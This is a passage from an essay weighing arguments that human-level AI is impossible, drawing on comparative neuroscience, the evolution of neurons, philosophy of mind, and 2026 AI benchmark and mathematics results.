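They illustrate this with corkscrews. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour does not help to pull a cork. A slightly longer handle does affect the pull, but this is only ordinary variation, so it fails the fourth. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two meet all the conditions, because they pull the cork by different mechanisms. According to Levin's (2016) review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not meet all the conditions.

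*Bird Brains* (Polger and Shapiro, 2017) applies the test to hearing. The neurons that process sound in a bird's pallium closely resemble those in a mammal's neocortex and are connected in nearly the same way. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the contrast between layers and clusters is probably irrelevant, like the colour of a corkscrew's handle. They relied partly on neuroscientist Harvey Karten's view that birds and mammals inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. The chicken studies of 2025 count against that view, but Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that the separately evolved circuits are surprisingly similar. The circuits could therefore work in the same way even if they did not come from a common ancestor.

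The octopus is a better candidate. Synapses in its vertical lobe can be strengthened for long periods without the NMDA receptors that many mammalian synapses need. Molecules do the strengthening in both cases, and the octopus and mammalian molecules differ more from each other than one octopus's differ from another's. This seems to meet all four conditions, but it shows only that two kinds of chemistry can strengthen a synapse, not that they can produce a whole mind.

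Polger and Shapiro's general answer to examples from memory, as Levin explains, is that "memory" covers several distinct capacities, so the different brains of sea slugs, mice and people may not all produce the same one. They accept that this can look like rescuing a theory by splitting every awkward example in two, but point out that scientists often divide kinds for good reasons.

Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* also discusses ferrets whose visual signals researchers had redirected to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, which suggests that a different part of the brain had taken over the job. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, and their sight was good only to the extent that the cells had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex. In a discussion below the piece, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that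 ferrets did not evolve to cope with such surgery. He suggested looking at systems that did evolve to cope with change, such as the reflex that steadies our view when we move our heads, which keeps working as a child's head grows.

The ferrets are evidence that a task can limit which circuits are able to perform it. But the limit is on how the circuits are wired, and an engineer can copy that wiring in another material.

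### Would a silicon mind be a different mechanism?

Polger and Shapiro are equally strict about imagined machines. In *Evidence and Modality*, they argue that even the claim that other materials *could* produce a mind needs evidence, and that imagining a clever robot can't establish it. Levin quotes their remark that "stories about Commander Data are not data", which refers to the android in *Star Trek*.

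They add that if a machine were psychologically like us, we could not simply assume that its parts would differ from our brains in a relevant way. Levin finds this puzzling, because if electronic circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard for similarity is so loose that the case looks like multiple realisation after all.

Either answer leaves AGI possible. If silicon and neurons differ only as a steel corkscrew differs from an aluminium one, a computer could contain the same mechanism as a brain. If they differ as a corkscrew with one lever differs from one with two, a computer might do the same job by a different mechanism. Polger and Shapiro's criticism weakens the claim that animals have already shown minds to be independent of their material, but it does not show that only neurons can think.

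An intelligent system without neurons would be clear evidence that intelligence does not require them. Animals cannot provide such an example, but some may have nervous systems that evolved separately from ours.

### Did neurons evolve twice?

Comb jellies, which are not closely related to jellyfish, are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have neurons, but sponges do not. Biologists long assumed that sponges branched off first from the other animals and that neurons evolved once, after that split.

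Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* describes how Casey Dunn and his colleagues challenged this view in 2008. They compared thousands of genes from 77 organisms and found that comb jellies had branched off first. Dozens of later papers have supported one side or the other. The question is hard because the two branchings may have been less than five million years apart, and more than half a billion years of later changes have obscured the evidence.

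Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, used the positions of genes on chromosomes instead of the genes' sequences. (Ctenophores are comb jellies.) When two chromosomes fuse and their genes mix, the change is very unlikely to reverse, just as more shuffling will not separate a red pack of cards from a blue one. They found seven sets of genes that had the same arrangement in comb jellies as in single-celled relatives of animals, while sponges shared a newer arrangement with jellyfish and with the group that includes humans. In four cases the genes had also mixed. This suggests that the fusions happened after comb jellies branched off from the other animals but before sponges did.

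Copley (2025) argues in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* that the statistics behind this result treated all the species as equally distant relatives, which made the shared arrangements look more significant than they were. A month earlier, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King had published an analysis in *Science* that favoured sponges. After Dunn and his colleagues found errors in it, Steenwyk and King asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did in February 2026 (Thorp, 2026, *Retraction of Research Article*). The retraction removes one piece of evidence for sponges but does not answer Copley's criticism.

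Even if comb jellies did branch off first, neurons may have evolved only once, in the first animals, and sponges may have lost them later. Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?* quotes the zoologist Max Telford, who finds this loss plausible because sponges sit still and filter food from the water. Myxozoans, tiny relatives of jellyfish, almost certainly lost a nervous system. Alternatively, the first animals may have had no neurons, and comb jellies may have evolved theirs separately.

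Comb jelly neurons are strange, which is some evidence that they evolved separately from those of other animals. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, reconstructed part of a young comb jelly from electron microscope images. Five neurons in its nerve net shared one continuous membrane and had no synapses between them, although the net did form synapses with other kinds of cell. The neurons also had ion channels much like those of other animals. Burkhardt and colleagues examined only one species at an early stage of life, and they left the question of origin open. Comb jelly neurons could also be strange because a very old nervous system changed a great deal.

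Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe the comb jelly's nerve net as a convergent solution to coordinating a body. Burkhardt has since gone further, saying in the University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain* that centralised nervous systems seem to have evolved more than once. But *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (August 2026) still treats the number of origins as unsettled.

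### What a second origin would add

Even if neurons evolved twice, the octopus's neurons and ours would share an origin. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the neurons of jellyfish and their relatives almost certainly share an origin with those of the large group that includes octopuses, crows, elephants and humans. The dispute is only about whether the neurons of comb jellies evolved separately.

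If comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals, then neurons themselves did not require extraordinary luck, since evolution produced them twice on one planet. This only partly answers Shulman's worry, which was that we may have been lucky to get a nervous system that evolution could easily extend. No comb jelly is known to be clever, while our kind of nervous system led to crows and people, as we would expect if ours was the lucky one. This is only weak evidence for luck, because most animals with our kind of neuron, such as worms, never became clever either.

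Comb jellies and humans are both made of living cells descended from the same single-celled ancestors. If neurons evolved separately in comb jellies, they would have arisen twice from the same basic material, which would give no direct evidence about what engineers could build from silicon.

### Theories that tie thought to life

Some philosophers and biologists think that having a mind depends on being alive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith set out one such view in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). Metabolism is the set of chemical reactions by which a cell obtains energy and maintains itself. Even a bacterium senses chemicals around it and changes course to find food. Godfrey-Smith, whose main concern is subjective experience, argues that minds grew out of this kind of self-maintenance, so we shouldn't assume that a system that copies only a brain's pattern of signals would have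 a mind.

In one thought experiment, someone replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person carries on as before. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, replies that a neuron's inputs and outputs include much more than electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, a gas, carries signals through brain tissue, including from blood vessels to nerve fibres. The molecule ATP, which cells use as fuel, also serves as a signal. Metabolism and information processing are so closely linked that a replacement able to do everything a neuron does might have to be very similar to one.

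This is a strong objection to replacing single neurons with chips. It is weaker against simulating a whole brain, because a simulated neuron does not have to release real nitric oxide if the cells that would respond to it are simulated too. Cao answers that such a simulation could require a prohibitive amount of computation, since simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount. That would rule out simulating every molecule, but nobody has shown that intelligence depends on so much detail.

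Cao also limits the conclusion. An answer is the same whether a machine speaks it or shows it on a screen, but Cao points out that this makes only the *output* independent of the material, not the process behind it. AGI is judged by its outputs. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific capacities in other materials, and mainly doubts that they could reproduce the whole range of a living animal's mental states. A sceptic could reply that general intelligence needs that whole range, but would then have to name a task that requires it.

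Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman apply the idea of life directly to AGI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. They reason roughly as follows:

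1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can write a complete list of affordances in advance.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot deal with them.
4. Organisms can, because they maintain themselves and so have goals of their own.
5. AGI is therefore impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms.

The doubtful step is from 2 to 3. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a program can interpret a sentence that nobody has written before. Similarly, a program that could predict what happens when a hard edge meets a tin lid could discover that a screwdriver opens tins, even if nobody had listed that use. Roli and colleagues might answer that programmers still decide in advance which properties of a screwdriver the program can represent. But a camera records shapes and movements that no programmer has named, and a learning system can find patterns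 in them. People also start with a fixed set of senses.

Step 4 may be right about where an organism's goals come from, but AGI would not need goals of its own, because people could give it tasks.

The fact that every intelligent animal is alive is not evidence for or against these theories. Evolution works only on things that reproduce, so every intelligence it produced would be alive whether or not intelligence requires life. Similarly, everything that could fly under its own power was alive until people built flying machines.

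### Intelligence without consciousness

Life-based theories are often about consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as the feeling of pain. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) write in the summary of their *Nature* article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, that "intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience". Someone could accept this and still expect machines to become as intelligent as people.

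In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth likewise questions whether computation is sufficient for consciousness. This is a separate question from whether computation is sufficient for proving theorems or diagnosing illnesses. However, in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in the book *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

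A sceptic could connect the two questions by arguing that some intellectual task requires consciousness. If so, and if machines cannot be conscious, they will keep failing at that task however much they improve at others. This claim can be tested only if the sceptic says which task it is.

### The same work done in another way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, reject the idea that machines must share our special features. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a machine could "do the same kind of work in a different way". Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a very different method from his to find winning moves. They say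 what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world.

This reply doesn't depend on multiple realisation. Even if Polger and Shapiro are right that Deep Blue and Kasparov shared no mental state, Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. Cao's argument doesn't refute the reply either, because the reply is about results, not the process that produces them.

But chess, like Go, is a closed game, and one success there doesn't show that another method exists for every task people can do. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that a difference in material or method is not enough to prove machines incapable. Building machines is the way to find out whether a different method is good enough for open-ended work, and current AI systems test this more directly than any animal does.

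### Which sceptical arguments animals can test

Clever animals can test some of the sceptics' claims about what intelligence needs, but not others:

| What intelligence supposedly needs | Can clever animals refute the claim? |
|---|---|
| A six-layered cortex | Yes, for the intelligence of crows and octopuses, which lack one |
| A large, heavy brain | Yes, for the intelligence of crows |
| A vertebrate brain | Yes, for the intelligence of octopuses |
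| Features of human neurons or genes, for human-level intelligence | No, because no other living species has reached that level |
| Quantum effects in microtubules | No, because all these animals have microtubules |
| Living cells, metabolism or a body | No, because every animal has them |

The other sceptical arguments do not depend on anatomy. Landgrebe and Smith consider a crow as much a complex system as a person, so they would expect crows to be intelligent and engineers to be unable to copy them. The variety of animal brains counts a little against their premise that emulating the *human* system is the only route, since clever problem solving evolved by several routes. They could reply that each route produced another complex system.

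Denning's argument about tacit knowledge is also mostly unaffected. A young octopus learns to open containers without parents or language, so knowledge can develop without anyone putting it into words. But the octopus learns with a body and inherited abilities, and Denning thinks a machine's lack of a biological body is part of its problem.

The argument from the amount of computing required concerns how hard it is to find a design for intelligence. Evolution has succeeded several times, which suggests that there is more than one design to find, but this hardly helps if the search is as hard as the Ingenia theorem implies. Suppose a search has to go through 2¹⁰⁰ programs one by one and only one works. If 1,000 work instead, the search becomes about 1,000 times shorter, but at a billion programs a second it would still take around 40 billion years.

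If anything, animals give some support to Dettmers's argument about chips. He thinks engineers will never match the compactness of living tissue, and a crow's small brain is further evidence of how much computation such tissue can fit into a little space.

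## What current AI systems show

Computers have no living cells, so we can use them to test directly whether intelligence requires living cells, which we cannot do with animals. If an AI system can do an intellectual task, that task does not require living cells. Failures are harder to interpret, because the cause could be the computer's material or just the program, which engineers can change.

By 2026 AI systems could do so many intellectual tasks that some academics and company executives said AGI had arrived.

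### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February that AI has "core cognitive abilities at levels comparable to human-level general intelligence" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Erika Johnson, writing for the university, presents the piece as an answer to Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine could pass as human in written conversation. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense but not in another.

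The dispute grew in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, who had called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived".

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which has a model operate an ordinary computer, Astra scored 72.6%. OpenAI put its average time at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 75 for the company's previous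 model. But Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line.

Astra had not taken some of the other tests. For Turing's conversation test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposed tests need a robot. In Steve Wozniak's, for example, a machine must go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

Some researchers date AGI much earlier. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that it arrived with the first large language models, which could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate qualities, so a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic, while the early language models were general despite being barely articulate. This definition is coherent, but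 a system could meet it while being worse than people at everything.

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much more than current models do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel denied that Astra is AGI because it only does things he could do himself, though faster. That is a strange reason, since a machine that could do *everything* Goertzel can do would easily meet the human standard. He also complained that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is more relevant.

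### Learning unfamiliar games

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are especially informative because the test measures how well a system learns something new. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and make a plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people could solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

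GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two earlier models.

In the standard set-up, which gave the lower score, the model keeps its written notes from one request to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The other set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit within the model's input limit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

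The two scores for Astra also came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% when it kept its reasoning. Depending on the effort level, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, but never fell below 96.7% when it kept its reasoning. Astra's lower scores therefore seem to be mostly due to forgetting rather than an inability to work out the games.

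The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The set-up that lets a model remember its reasoning between moves is probably a fairer comparison with people, since the human players could also remember theirs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from outside researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy optimisation of its prompts. That may be true of some tests, but letting a model remember its own reasoning does not give it instructions for winning a game.

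With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Human players received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. Astra needed little experience of each game but used far more resources than a person, which partly supports Bach's complaint.

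ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has neither.

### Contaminated tests and Goodhart's law

Landgrebe and Smith replied to such results in October 2026. They argue that high scores are poor evidence of general ability, because companies train and adjust their models to do well on the tests.

One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

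Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it. SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code to limit leaks, gives some indication of the overall effect. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gap is partly due to the new problems being harder.

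Selective reporting can also raise scores. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and some companies privately tested many versions of a model on it and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 19 points too high.

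Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They admit, however, that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis", because a test that overstates an ability does not show that the ability is absent.

They also predict that AI systems will fail tests if researchers keep the test material out of the training data, renew it continuously and prevent companies from optimising for it, because the systems cannot cope with text sequences that were not in their training data.

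ARC-AGI-3 already comes fairly close to such a test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk of leaks. The protection isn't perfect, since testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to its computers, and the company can practise on the public games. But Astra had to learn the rules of games that ARC Prize had kept unpublished. Landgrebe and Smith could reply, as they did about Go, that these games are closed worlds. But that would be a different claim, because the obstacle would then be open-endedness rather than novelty.

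### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An unsolved mathematical problem is an even better safeguard against leaks, because no solution exists for a model to memorise. The Riemann hypothesis, unproven since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by less than about 1.1 million.

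The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed to prove it. However, the model showed that at least 67.2% of these points satisfy the hypothesis, whereas mathematicians had previously known this for at least 41.6%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Lean community examined it the next day. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. The community announced that it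 had "full confidence" in the result (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for a proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because the proof was a joint effort, it doesn't show that Claude could have succeeded alone.

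Other results needed less human help. Torres mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with that solution, because a more capable model produced it. The warning bears on whether Astra is AGI, but the solution is still evidence of what machines can do.

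These results are evidence against the idea that machines can't do mathematics requiring insight, but they do not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. That argument is about what a formal system can prove, and a proof in Lean is by definition one that a formal system can express. A computer could in principle find any such proof by trying every possible text in order, but in practice this would be hopeless. Even if there were only two options for each of the 17 million lines, there would be 2 to the power 17 million combinations. Alpöge and Claude must have had a much better way to search, and choosing promising directions is a large part of what people mean by mathematical intuition.

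A machine's ability to find a proof doesn't depend on whether people understand it. A sceptic might object that nobody yet understands this one, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as the least "digested" of three results announced that day. But this objection is about the proof's value to people. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real goal, human understanding.

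People have also learned from some machine proofs. Human experts have worked through an earlier AI proof, discussed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering". In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster compares the solution of the fluid problem to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

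Landgrebe and Smith could call mathematics another closed world, because it has exact rules and a computer can check each step. But the mathematical results weaken another part of their case, which rests on their doubt that the human mind can ever create the mathematics needed to model complex systems. Even if they are right about people, machines now produce new mathematical ideas too.

### Paid freelance work

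Ordinary paid work is less clearly defined than mathematics, since a client's instructions may be vague and nobody can prove that a design is good. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra, the model Huang and Brockman were talking about, therefore fell short of the professional on nearly four projects in five. This is good evidence against the claim that Astra can do whatever people can do.

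However, 100% would be too high a standard. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, but not always. The projects also come from different trades, and few freelancers could do them all. Even so, 41.3% is below the level of a professional working in their own trade.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took about 13 months. If machines could not do this kind of work at all, we would expect scores to stay close to zero. Scores could still level off before reaching the human standard. The index covers only projects done on a computer and delivered as a finished product, so it doesn't test tasks such as looking after children, where circumstances change from minute to minute.

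### Strange intelligence

One system can apparently help to prove the Riemann hypothesis while a similar one fails at a routine freelance job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect such combinations. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Like Kelly, they think nobody can measure it on a single scale without deciding arbitrarily how much each goal counts.

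They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern in AI "strange intelligence". An octopus is fairly strange to us, but like us it has to find food and a mate. AI systems did not evolve under such pressures, and they work in very different ways, so we should expect their mistakes to look odd to us.

An adversarial image is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make an image-recognition program give the wrong label, so that it might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these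 that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure at one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has humanlike abilities in general.

This is right about whether a system is intelligent, but AGI is a more demanding standard. If AGI must match people at every intellectual task, a system that has a lasting failure at even one thing ordinary people can do is not AGI. So if Toby Walsh is right that people will find trivial things Astra cannot do, those failures could refute Brockman, but they would not show that AGI is impossible.

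Language models also sometimes produce false claims worded as confidently as true ones. People make confident errors too, but Burnell and colleagues would test ten faculties, including knowledge of one's own thinking. A model that was worse than most people at judging when its answers might be wrong would therefore fail their standard, even if it excelled at mathematics.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention that AI systems struggle with manual dexterity and with reliably interpreting everyday scenes. Poor dexterity does not count against AGI if AGI is defined by intellectual tasks. But it means that current systems are not yet a proper test of Denning's claim that machines cannot acquire bodily skills such as a violinist's.

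### Which claims have been put to the test

Some arguments that human-level AI is impossible came with predictions that people can now check, while others imply nothing about how a machine will perform at any particular task.

| Argument | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolelis: the brain is not computable | Text composed by computers will have no metaphors or irony | Failed |
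| Van Rooij and colleagues: learning human behaviour is intractable | Existing systems cannot reliably beat chance at acting like a human | Failed for written conversation |
| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model complex systems | AI will fail when test material is new | Failed for ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics, undecided for open-ended tasks |
| Dettmers: chips are reaching physical limits | Scaling will run out by about the end of 2027 | Too early to tell |
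| Kelly: every design involves trade-offs | No single system will do everything better than people | Not refuted so far |
| Penrose: human understanding is not computable | None about a particular practical task | No benchmark could refute it |
| Intelligence requires life or consciousness | None until someone names a task that requires them | No benchmark could refute it |

The failed predictions do not refute the theories behind them. Nicolelis could be wrong about irony and still be right that the brain does something uncomputable. But he presented the prediction as a consequence of his view, so its failure makes that view less credible. The Ingenia theorem is even harder to test, because it concerns unlimited growth and every benchmark is finite.

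Landgrebe and Smith's main claim is that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A working AGI would refute it, but they argue that a high score on a fixed test shows only that a system can handle that kind of test. A driving test has the same limit, since it covers only a few roads on one day, but people still accept it as evidence that someone can drive. If every task a machine masters is afterwards called a closed world, the claim cannot be refuted, but we can no longer use it to predict what machines will fail to do.

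They avoided this problem by naming tasks in advance, such as minding young children in a playground and answering a heckler wittily. A machine might fail in the playground because its robot body is clumsy. Answering a heckler is a better test of intelligence, since a machine needs only a microphone, a loudspeaker and a quick reply.
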